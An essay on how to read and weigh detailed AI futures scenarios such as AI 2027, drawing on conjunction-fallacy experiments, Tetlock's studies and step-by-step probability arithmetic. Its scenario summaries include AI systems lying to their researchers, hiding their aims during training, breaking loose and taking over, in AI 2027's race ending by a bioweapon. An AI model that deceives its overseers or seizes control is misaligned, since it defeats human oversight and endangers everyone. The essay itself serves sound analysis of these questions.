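# Detailed AI scenarios: how to judge, build, score and use them in the light of scenario planning's record

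## What a detailed AI scenario is and what it can claim

*AI 2027* is a story about the near future of artificial intelligence that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published on 3 April 2025. It starts in mid-2025, with AI agents that can order a burrito but fail at many other tasks, and goes month by month from January 2027. A fictional American company named OpenBrain automates its own programming and then its own research. China steals one of its models. Then OpenBrain's researchers discover that their newest system has been lying to them, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company presses on, the US government uses the AI throughout the military and the civil service, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company falls back on systems that people can monitor, then builds a superintelligence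 (an AI far beyond human ability) that obeys a small committee of executives and officials, who use it fairly well. The story reached people well outside the field, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its readers have to decide how far it should change what they believe or do.

That depends on what sort of claim the story makes. On a single page, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their "best guess" and "one of many possible futures", and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". These statements are compatible, but it isn't obvious how.

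### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a connected account of how events might unfold from the present to some later state. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date and ideally a probability, that can turn out to be right or wrong. In *AI 2027*, the stock market rises 30% in 2026, which taken alone is a forecast. The surrounding passage is a scenario because it connects that forecast to others. In it, a new model ten times cheaper than the last sets off both a boom and a jobs scare, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

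Specialists have disagreed about what "scenario" means since the 1960s. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than these disputes suggest. In their composite definition, a scenario concerns the future and the outside forces at work in it, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a narrative, and belongs to a set of systematically prepared alternatives. *AI 2027* barely meets the last condition, since it is one story with a fork near the end. But Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on a single tradition, which developed at the oil company Shell, and other people use the word more loosely. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, deliberately included predictions because many practitioners use the word that way. They conceded that Herman Kahn, the American strategist who brought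 the word into planning, would have objected.

### Where the method came from

Kahn worked at RAND, the American defence research institute, where he made up stories about how wars might start and escalate. Hollywood had by then replaced the word "scenario" with "screenplay". Spaniol and Rowland recount that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the older word to Kahn because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and that Kahn liked it because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting.

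In France, Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel arrived at a similar practice at about the same time. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes how the two schools then diverged. The Americans came to judge how likely outcomes were (whatever Kahn himself thought of forecasting), while the French asked more about what ought to happen. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, who shaped scenario planning at Shell in the early 1970s, knew both approaches but adopted neither. A Shell scenario had to be plausible, but nobody had to say how probable or desirable it was. In the early experiments Wack accepted any story that was logically possible, but this produced too many to be useful.

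Shell's version of scenario planning became the dominant one. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell planner and a former Shell executive, cite a US government report from the early 2000s which estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process. The long record cited in favor of scenario planning therefore comes mostly from sets of plausible stories without probabilities. That record, whatever its value, does not automatically apply to a single story that its writers present as the most likely future.

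### Three kinds of scenario

The way researchers sort scenarios still reflects the old split between probable, plausible and preferred futures. Börjeson and colleagues classify scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen or how to reach a specific target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these questions to predictive, explorative and normative (or prescriptive) thinking.

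A predictive scenario shows what its author thinks most likely. *AI 2027* is the main AI example, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The single most likely course of events, the modal path, may still be very unlikely, because it is one of thousands of possible courses. The most likely date may also be unlikely. The team's modal year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) was 2027, but their medians, the years by which they put the chance at one half, were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and a little less in each year after that. The most likely year is then 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI does not arrive that year, and the running total does not pass one half until 2030.

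The team held roughly this position. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the blog post that announced the story, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" (the point at which AI research done by AI far outpaces human research) had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working. They kept the story's 2027 date because Kokotajlo still considered that the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a one-in-five chance of things going that fast or faster. In November 2025, the team added a correction to the top of the page because enough readers had taken 2027 for a firm date.

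A predictive scenario fails when events turn out differently, but some failures are worse than others. A scenario that predicts events two years too early has failed less badly than one whose central mechanism, such as AI speeding up AI research, never starts.

An exploratory scenario shows what could happen, and it nearly always comes as part of a set. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. In Slow Burn, progress slackens, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, it beats experts at virtually all of them, and systems with goals their makers did not intend pose severe risks. The office states that the five are "not predictions" and declines to estimate how likely any of them is. For its first set, made in 2023,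 it combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertain factors, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative from a shortlist of 13. The 2026 set follows the same method with six factors. All five 2026 scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against them.

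Such a set fails if none of its stories prepared anybody for the future that arrives, but this failure is hard to detect. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of all five scenarios and perhaps to pass from one into another, so hardly any course of events could show the set to be wrong. That matters a lot to anyone who hopes to learn from the scenarios which world is coming, though it may not matter much for testing a policy against several different worlds.

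A prescriptive scenario shows what its author thinks should be done. The main AI example is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo founded, published on 9 July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, the project's announcement says, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The project describes the story as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but adds that only adopting the plan is the recommendation, and that the effects that follow are predictions. Those predictions are therefore conditional on governments adopting the plan.

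Such a story is not refuted if governments ignore it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. It would count against the story to show that the plan would not have the described effects once in force, or that there is no believable way for it to be adopted. The project is open to the second criticism because it calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". One reader raised it in a comment under the announcement, objecting that the story never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, despite strong political motives for doing so.

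These tests are not interchangeable. It would be a mistake to mark down Slow Burn because progress didn't slow, or to excuse *AI 2027* on the ground that scenarios aren't predictions, when its writers said theirs was one.

A single document can mix these kinds, though, as *AI 2040* and *AI 2027* both do. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, without aiming at any particular outcome. They added the slowdown ending later because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. I think readers should therefore not treat the two endings as equally good guesses, because the second is closer to an exploration of what could go right.

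### The main AI scenarios

Two more terms sort AI scenarios by subject. A takeover scenario is one in which AI systems gain lasting control that people cannot reverse. A transition scenario tells how society passes from today's AI to AI that exceeds people at nearly all work, whatever the outcome. *AI 2027* is a transition scenario, and its race ending is a takeover. In order of publication, the ones that come up most are these:

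- Paul Christiano (2019), an AI safety researcher, told a takeover story in two parts in *What failure looks like*: people gradually lose their say to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, and then influence-seeking systems break loose during a crisis.
- Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a year-by-year history of 2022 to 2026 in *What 2026 looks like*, and stopped before AI overtakes people.
- Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, extended trend lines to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that a US government AGI project would follow by 2027 or 2028.
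- *AI 2027* (April 2025) is the sequel that Kokotajlo had meant to write in 2021 and, in his words, "chickened out" of.
- The Government Office for Science published its five scenarios for 2030 on 15 June 2026.
- The AI Futures Project followed with *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026.

AI scenarios vary widely in how many specific claims they make. Christiano's story has no dates. Kokotajlo found it useful but complained in *What 2026 looks like* that it gave no durations "or any numbers at all really". He also quoted another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who wanted somebody to write down world GDP for every year up to the intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner's 165 pages are an argument with a story running through it. The later *AI 2027* specifies how many gigabytes Chinese spies take from each server.

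### What detail costs

All that detail has a price in probability. The conjunction rule states that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The reason is that every case in which both happen is already a case in which A happens. The probability that several events all happen is their joint probability. To work it out one needs a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B | A). With made-up numbers for two events from *AI 2027*:

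P(a company automates its AI research) = 0.5, and P(China steals its model | it has done so) = 0.6  
P(both) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

Even if the theft were certain once the research was automated, the probability of both could not exceed 0.5. Each further event multiplies that probability by a number no greater than one, so adding events cannot make the story more likely, however coherent it is. Psychologists have found, though, that people often think a story more likely when it includes a fitting detail.

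The people who write these scenarios know the rule. "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely," Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like*. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 story, *What 2026 looks like*, one year at a time, starting with 2022 and assuming each year had happened before he wrote the next. This guards against working backwards from a chosen ending, which is how he thinks most stories get written. But each year only has to be believable given the year before, so the five years together can still be improbable. Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge from his account quickly. He claimed only that he knew of no other story with as much detail that was clearly more plausible.

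The rule also limits what a sceptic can conclude from rejecting a detailed story. In the example, the chance of automated research with a theft is 0.3, and the chance of automated research without one is 0.2. A reader who decides that China will never steal the model has rejected the story as told, but on these numbers has no reason yet to lower the 0.5 chance of automated research. Christiano likewise gives up on any exact picture of the catastrophe but keeps the general claim that if training routinely produces influence-seeking systems and nobody can weed them out, things will probably go badly. That claim covers his own story and many he never wrote, so it is at least as probable as any of them. It needs its own argument, but pointing out that the story has too many steps does not answer it.

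## How detail changes what readers believe

People who accept the conjunction rule when they see it stated often break it when they judge a particular story. They judge several events together to be more probable than one of those events alone, a mistake that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They put dozens of problems to more than 3,000 people, mostly students but also doctors and professional forecasters.

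### The Linda problem

In the best-known problem, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable. But 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked it higher, and so did 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in the subject.

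Tversky and Kahneman explained this by representativeness. People judge how probable something is by how well it matches a picture in their heads, rather than by working out how often it would be true. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism to the bank job makes the statement fit her better. When a separate group ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each category, their ranking was almost identical to the ranking by probability (a correlation of 0.98). When the researchers left out the sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", nearly everyone obeyed the rule.

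Expertise in the subject didn't help. The researchers asked 103 hospital doctors about patients such as a woman with blood clots in her lungs. Among the doctors who compared a very unusual symptom (partial paralysis, in her case) with the same symptom plus a typical one (shortness of breath), an average of 91% thought the combination more probable. Taking "partial paralysis" to mean partial paralysis with no other symptoms would have excused them, but 60 of the 62 doctors whom the researchers asked about this said they had not done so.

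A scenario about the future depends more on cause and effect than on resemblance, and causal links can mislead people in the same way. In another problem, a health survey picks Mr F. at random from the men of British Columbia. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The researchers then changed the combined statement so that the man over 55 was Mr G., another man picked at random. The share of students making the error fell to 29%, although the separate facts were exactly as likely as before. Much of the error therefore came from the link between age and heart attacks.

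### The forecasters in Istanbul

The test closest to AI scenarios was held in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the probability that, in the same year, Russia would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend relations. Both groups used a nine-point scale from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more". The researchers also asked the forecasters a second pair of questions, about oil, and had asked 245 students similar pairs that April.

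| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet diplomatic break | Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowning over 1,000 in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers can't dominate. The forecasters rated the break and the invasion together as more than three times as probable as the break alone, although the two can't both happen without the break.

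Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises people's estimate of the second. Similarly, a reader of *AI 2027* judges how likely each month's events are given those of the month before.

They thought a scenario could stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible, or help set bounds on its probability, but that relying mainly on scenarios to judge probabilities could be "highly misleading". A political analyst can improve a scenario by adding plausible causes and typical consequences, although each addition can only lower its probability. They also warned that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan that works. A careful plan may be just as likely to fail, but it can fail in many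 ways, each of them unlikely, so its failure doesn't make a good story.

### Whether people misread the question

Some psychologists thought that most of these people had made no mistake. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, pointed out that "probable" in ordinary speech can also mean plausible, credible or supported by the evidence. They argued that the Linda problem pushes people towards these meanings. People normally assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, and the sketch of Linda would be irrelevant to the comparison if "probable" had its mathematical sense.

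Eighteen students in Munich answered the Linda problem and then explained the word "probability" to an imaginary person with limited German. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule, and twelve of those gave no mathematical explanation of the word. In a second study, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, so the description of her had already served a purpose before they judged the probabilities. Of these students, 59% broke the rule, compared with 88% of those who went straight to the probabilities.

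The rate fell much further when the researchers asked for numbers of people. They described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. Only 3 of 23 students broke the rule. When the researchers instead said that Linda had been picked at random from the same 200 women and asked for the "probability" of each statement, 16 of 24 broke it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer concluded that the word "probability" caused much of the effect, though they thought that asking for estimates instead of rankings accounted for about half the improvement.

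Tversky and Kahneman had already found that counting helps. In a version of the heart-attack question, asking how many of 100 men, rather than what percentage, cut the error rate from 65% to 25%. They thought this was because counting lets people see that one group is contained in the other. They had also run a test that avoided the word "probable". Students could win $25 by choosing a sequence of colours that then came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does, but 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer replied that the students may have ignored the order and bet on the number of each colour, in which case the longer sequence is the better bet (about an 8% chance against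 4%).

Kahneman and Hertwig eventually agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. By then they were also arguing about the word "and". In "we invited friends and colleagues", "and" includes people who are only friends or only colleagues, so participants might likewise have counted everyone who was a bank teller or a feminist. Hertwig proposed the clearer wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that it would remove the effect, while Kahneman predicted that it would not.

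Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda would fit one description. In some experiments, participants also judged unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers. These were the average answers:

| Description | One filler | No filler | Five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
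| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers who are also feminists, worded with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| The same, worded with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Neither man had predicted this pattern. With a filler to compare against, Hertwig's clearer wording made no difference, and people still gave the feminist bank tellers a higher number. Without one, his wording removed the effect. The two agreed that comparison makes the error more likely, but disagreed about why. Kahneman thought that comparing leads people to rely on a mental picture, while a question on its own makes them think about what it literally means. Hertwig noticed that five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but hardly changed the estimate for "and are", which he read as a fall in the plain category rather than a rise in the detailed one.

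The effect also varies between stories. In the first experiment it didn't appear with a second character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a study whose plan they had registered in advance. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online record of replications, they found the effect with Linda but not with James, and no support for the idea that an ambiguous "and" explains the effect.

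The argument about "probable" is weaker against the Istanbul test than against the Linda problem. The forecasters gave percentages, and their question had no character sketch that would be pointless under a mathematical reading. Some of them may still have judged how believable the story felt and reported that as a percentage. Readers of AI scenarios may do the same, and anyone who then uses the number as a probability will be misled.

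### Causes that nobody had thought of

A better objection to the Istanbul test is that the forecasters who judged the diplomatic break alone may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. The other group's longer question mentioned this possible cause, so they could reasonably have rated the break as more likely. No forecaster judged both statements, so it may be that nobody broke the conjunction rule. Someone who put the invasion and the break together at 0.47% might, if asked, have put the break alone at 0.6%.

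Some of the 1983 results fit this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive to a crime tended to make people judge it more likely when the motive was plausible but did not immediately come to mind. They suspected that the oil question showed a smaller effect because anyone imagining a large drop in oil consumption would think of high prices anyway.

But this could explain the whole difference only if the forecasters had missed most of the risk. If 0.47% was the right estimate for the break and the invasion together, the right estimate for the break alone was at least as high, so forecasters who gave it 0.14% had missed at least 70% of the risk. These were mostly professional analysts, and Poland had been under martial law since December 1981. Some may well have failed to connect Poland with the question, but it's hard to believe that nearly all of them did.

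The objection also cannot explain the tests in which each person saw both statements. In October 1980, 93 people ranked how likely various results were for the tennis champion Björn Borg if he reached the 1981 Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% ranked losing the first set and winning the match as more likely than losing the first set. Anyone comparing the two statements has already read about the comeback and can consider it when judging both.

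The likeliest explanation of the Istanbul result is therefore a mixture. Some forecasters learned of a cause they had neglected, and some gave a coherent story more credit than it deserved. The experiment can't show whether 0.14% was too low or 0.47% too high. (Neither event happened in 1983, which is almost no help in choosing between estimates this small.)

This matters for AI scenarios because learning of a new cause is a good reason to change one's mind. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI takeover at 5%, and has never considered that a company might use AI to speed up its own AI research. After reading *AI 2027*, the reader decides that a takeover by that route has a 4% chance. The total can then reasonably rise to 9%, or less if some of those takeovers would have happened by another route anyway. The chance of the exact story must stay well below 4%, because the same route could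 involve a different company, in a different year, without any theft by China. Learning of the new cause therefore can't justify giving this particular story a 10% chance.

### Spelling out the possibilities

Hertwig's remark about the bank tellers and the objection about Poland both suggest that people may underrate an event when its description is bare. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around this in 1994. In support theory, people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is A's share of the total:

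P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A can happen in two separate ways, A₁ and A₂, then mentioning them tends to increase its support, and judging each one separately tends to increase the total further:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The unpacking effect is the rise in an event's judged probability when the ways it could happen are spelled out. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader gives "AI takes over by 2040" a support of 2 and "AI does not take over by 2040" a support of 8. The reader's probability of a takeover is 2/10, or 20%. Somebody then describes a takeover by a system that hides its aims during training, a takeover by gradual handover of decisions, and "any other kind". Support for a takeover rises to 3, and the probability to 3/11, or about 27%, although the reader has learned nothing about which of these things will happen.

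Detail can also make a takeover seem less likely. The same person could spell out ways a takeover might be avoided: progress stalls, governments agree on limits, researchers learn to detect dishonest systems, companies keep AI away from critical decisions. If that raised the support for "no takeover" from 8 to 12, the probability of a takeover would return to 3/15, or 20%. A fair comparison needs about as much detail on each side, but people who write a story about one outcome rarely spell out the other.

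The unpacking effect differs from the conjunction fallacy, in which a person judges one story more likely than the broader outcome that contains it. Unpacking raises the estimate for the broader outcome itself. This may be an improvement if the first estimate neglected real possibilities, but the theory does not determine whether 20% or 27% is the better estimate.

Explaining why an outcome might happen can also make people too confident that it will. Global Cognition describes an experiment in which students had to predict the result of a match between two teams. Some first wrote down why team A might win convincingly, and they became overconfident that it would. Others also explained an alternative, and they were less biased towards any one result, even if the alternative was only a narrower win for team A.

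On this evidence, the two endings of *AI 2027* should make readers less sure of either. They can't do the same for the part before the fork, which has only one version.

### Tetlock's experts

If explaining a second outcome helps, a whole set of scenarios might help more. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock 2017; first published in 2005), where he measured how well they judge political events. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are readier to doubt themselves. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, notes that foxes did better at calibration (events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time) and discrimination (they give higher probabilities to what happens than to what doesn't). The scenario exercises in chapter 7 of Tetlock's book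 were an exception to this pattern.

Tetlock asked experts to imagine possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. In one Canadian story, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, and Alberta considers closer ties with the United States. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*, on Bet On It. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the experts rated nearly every outcome as more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

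The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. The investment researcher LeCompte is more cautious in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, and calls the evidence on accuracy "limited".

Imagining scenarios distorted judgment most among foxes working on their own subject. LeCompte reports that imagining a future raised its judged probability more among experts than among "dilettantes", who were accomplished professionals in other fields. The effect was larger for futures that involved change than for those that continued the status quo, and it grew with the amount of detail. Caplan argues that hedgehogs were less affected because their dogmatism, for once, protected them by making them dismiss strange possibilities out of hand. Specialists may also have thought of more facts that fitted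 each story.

When Tetlock pointed out that their numbers didn't add up, hedgehogs tended to go back to the probabilities they had given before the exercise, while foxes shifted towards the relative probabilities they had arrived at during it. The stories therefore still influenced the foxes' answers after they had corrected the arithmetic.

This is consistent with the experiment with the two teams, because explaining a second result can make people less sure of the first when the two compete directly. Tetlock's experts had many possibilities to consider, and as they followed one in detail, it became harder to keep the others in mind. People who imagine more futures can therefore become less attached to a favourite and still give too much probability to the whole set.

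His exercises also helped experts, hedgehogs and foxes alike, remember their own earlier forecasts more accurately by having them imagine how past events might have gone differently. But the experts again gave the alternatives probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

### What a reader of one scenario gets wrong

A reader of *AI 2027* could make three different errors, and catching one doesn't catch the others.

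A reader overrates a conjunction if they give a 15% chance to a takeover by the route in the story but a 10% chance to a takeover by any route. These numbers can't both be right, and the reader can see this by writing them side by side. Tversky and Kahneman cut the error rate on their heart-attack question to 11% by having people count cases out of 100 and also estimate how many of the men were over 55. But in ordinary life, hardly anyone asks a reader for both numbers.

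**Readers can overrate the path that a story describes.** For example, a reader might give AI takeover a 15% chance in total, with 13 of those points going to the route in the story. These estimates satisfy the conjunction rule, since the route is no more likely than takeover as a whole. But 13% may still be far too high, and only evidence about the steps themselves can show that.

**Readers underrate the paths that nobody has described.** The same reader has left just 2 points for every other kind of takeover, including the gradual loss of control in Christiano's story and any that no author has written up. Sceptics make the same error when they dismiss takeover altogether because they don't believe OpenBrain's model would be stolen. Readers can just as easily neglect the ways in which nothing dramatic happens. A chip shortage, a cautious board or an unexpectedly hard research problem could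 each stop the story, and few people would read a long account of any of them.

The main risk for someone who reads a single scenario is overrating the path it describes. The reader sees one chain of causes in detail and no comparable alternative, as the Istanbul forecasters did when they tripled their estimate. The probability given to that path often comes from paths the scenario doesn't describe, and which of those lose probability determines whether the reader ends up too worried about takeover or not worried enough. This is an inference from experiments about bank tellers, diplomats and Canada. A long argued scenario with published research behind it may affect people differently, partly because it gives them more real evidence.

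An easy precaution is to write down a probability for the outcome before reading, and afterwards to divide 100 points among a takeover by roughly this route, a takeover by any other route, and no takeover. The reader then can't rate the story as more probable than the outcome, and has to give a probability to the paths the story leaves out. The division can still be wrong, as Tetlock's foxes found when they made their numbers consistent, so the earlier figure is a useful check. If the probability of takeover has risen from 5% to 25%, the reader can ask which new fact or cause accounts for the 20 points, and reverse any part of the rise that remains unexplained.

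## Estimating the probability of a scenario with many steps

The usual way to estimate how many of those 100 points belong to the story's route is to break the story into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. Most mistakes come from picking the wrong steps, or from judging each step as if it were independent of the earlier ones.

### From a story to a list of steps

The work starts with a list of everything the story claims, most of which can then go. An essential step is one without which the conclusion doesn't follow. An illustrative detail could be different and leave the conclusion standing. To tell them apart, one changes an item and asks whether the ending could still happen. For the race ending of *AI 2027*, the sorting might look like this:

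| In the story | What the ending needs |
|---|---|
| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | Nothing |
| 10,000 people protest in Washington | Nothing |
| OpenBrain automates its own research | Some company hands most AI research over to AI |
| China steals one of OpenBrain's models | The people in charge feel too much pressure to stop |
| OpenBrain's newest system lies to its researchers | The systems have aims that nobody intended and nobody corrects |
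| The US government uses the AI throughout the military and civil service | The systems gain enough power to act against people |
| The AI kills everyone with a bioweapon | People cannot take control back |

The theft is the hardest item to place. It matters in the story because it tightens the race, but a rival that caught up by its own efforts would have the same effect, so the list needs to include only the pressure from a close rival. Replacing an event with a more general condition raises the step's probability, but a condition as vague as "governments respond badly" is too general to estimate usefully.

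Whether a step is essential depends on the conclusion. Automated AI research is essential to a takeover by this route, but not to takeover in general, because Christiano's story of gradually losing control doesn't require it. Similarly, the date "by 2027" is essential to a claim about 2027 but illustrative in a claim about this century.

Each essential step then gets a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and the product is the probability of the route:

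P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

This formula is exact, whatever the steps are. Finally, one adds the probabilities of the other routes to the same outcome.

The probability of a scenario falls quickly as steps are added. Ten steps at 90% each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while ten steps at 80% each give about 11%. Few people could defend choosing 90% over 80% for a step in an AI scenario, yet that choice changes the answer by a factor of three. It is therefore worth running the calculation twice, with the lowest and highest figures one would accept for each step.

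### Steps with a common cause

The formula requires conditional probabilities, but people often estimate how likely each step looks today by itself. The two can differ greatly when one underlying fact makes all the steps more likely.

Suppose AI research may turn out to be easy to speed up (a "fast" world, 40% likely) or hard (a "slow" world, 60% likely). A story has five steps. In the fast world each has a 95% chance, and in the slow world each has a 30% chance, whatever happened at the steps before. Seen from today, any one step has this probability:

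0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.56

Someone who treats the steps as independent will multiply 0.56 by itself five times and get 5.5%. The true joint probability comes from working out each world separately:

0.4 × 0.95⁵ + 0.6 × 0.30⁵ = 0.31

It is more than five times as high. The same 31% comes out of the step-by-step formula if the conditional probabilities are right:

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far | Chance that the world is fast, given this step |
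|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 68% |
| 2 | 74% | 42% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 36% | 95% |
| 4 | 92% | 33% | 99% |
| 5 | 94% | 31% | Over 99% |

Each step that happens is evidence that the world is fast, which makes the next step more likely. The fifth step has a 94% chance once the first four have happened, though its chance as estimated today is only slightly above 50%. Nearly all of the scenario's 31% probability comes from the fast world, so the reader can save effort by estimating the chance of that world first and then the chance of the scenario within it.

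One step can also make a later step less likely. For example, an early AI disaster could frighten governments into strict controls that reduce the chance of a later takeover. Suppose two steps each look 50% likely today, but the second has only a 20% chance if the first happens. The chance of both is then 10%, whereas multiplying the two 50% figures as if the steps were independent gives 25%.

### Adding the other routes

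A route's probability is only part of the probability of where it leads. Suppose a reader has six stories that end in a takeover, no two of which can both come true, and gives each a 3% chance. The reader also allows 5% for routes that nobody has described:

6 × 3% + 5% = 23%

Each of the six stories is improbable, but the outcome still has nearly a one-in-four chance.

The addition works only because the routes exclude each other. Real stories overlap. A takeover might involve both a stolen model and a slow handover of decisions, and counting it under both headings makes the total too high. If the six routes and the unlisted remainder were independent rather than exclusive, the chance of at least one would be about 21%. Overlap matters much more when the individual figures are larger. The 5% for unlisted routes is a guess that no calculation can improve, but leaving it out amounts to guessing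 zero.

### Detail as a burden

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known warnings against believing a long story too readily and against dismissing one too readily. The earlier warning is *Burdensome Details* (2007), an essay on the site Read the Sequences. In it, Yudkowsky considers how the forecasters in Istanbul could have avoided the conjunction fallacy when each saw only one version of the question. He says they should have noticed the word "and", been alarmed, and cut their estimates by a factor of at least four.

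He suggests measuring a claim's "absurdity" in bits, where each bit halves the probability. One of the older experiments asked about President Reagan. A reader might give one bit to Reagan cutting support for local governments (a 1 in 2 chance) and four bits to his supporting unwed mothers (1 in 16). Together, the two claims have five bits, or a 1 in 32 chance. People tend to average the bits instead of adding them, so the pair seems less absurd than the unbelievable claim alone. Strictly, the second figure should be the absurdity of Reagan supporting unwed mothers given that he cut support for local governments. That figure would be lower than four bits if he might have traded one policy for the other.

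Yudkowsky also describes a listener who was very attracted to a theory that universes replicate through black holes that advanced civilisations manufacture. The listener had heard some support for the claim that universes replicate and treated it as support for the whole theory. *Burdensome Details* recommends asking how anyone knows each separate detail. If a futurist predicts that China will reject an arms treaty, for example, this means asking how the futurist knows it will be China.

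That question is worth asking about *AI 2027*, and for many of its details the answer would be that nobody knows. But doubts about a detail don't undermine the essential steps.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Trump passed the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%.

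Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this as its main example of a general error, in which people divide an event into stages, give each a probability, and multiply these to get a small number that reflects the method more than the event. It lists three causes. People estimate each stage from their present view of the world, when they should imagine that all the earlier stages have happened and surprised them. They treat stages as necessary when the event could happen without them. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes any event look unlikely, which gives a motivated sceptic a reason to add more.

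Yudkowsky works out that, for the last two stages, the market price implied roughly a 90% chance of collecting the remaining delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. Without a market price, both figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who had learned to distrust their own certainty.

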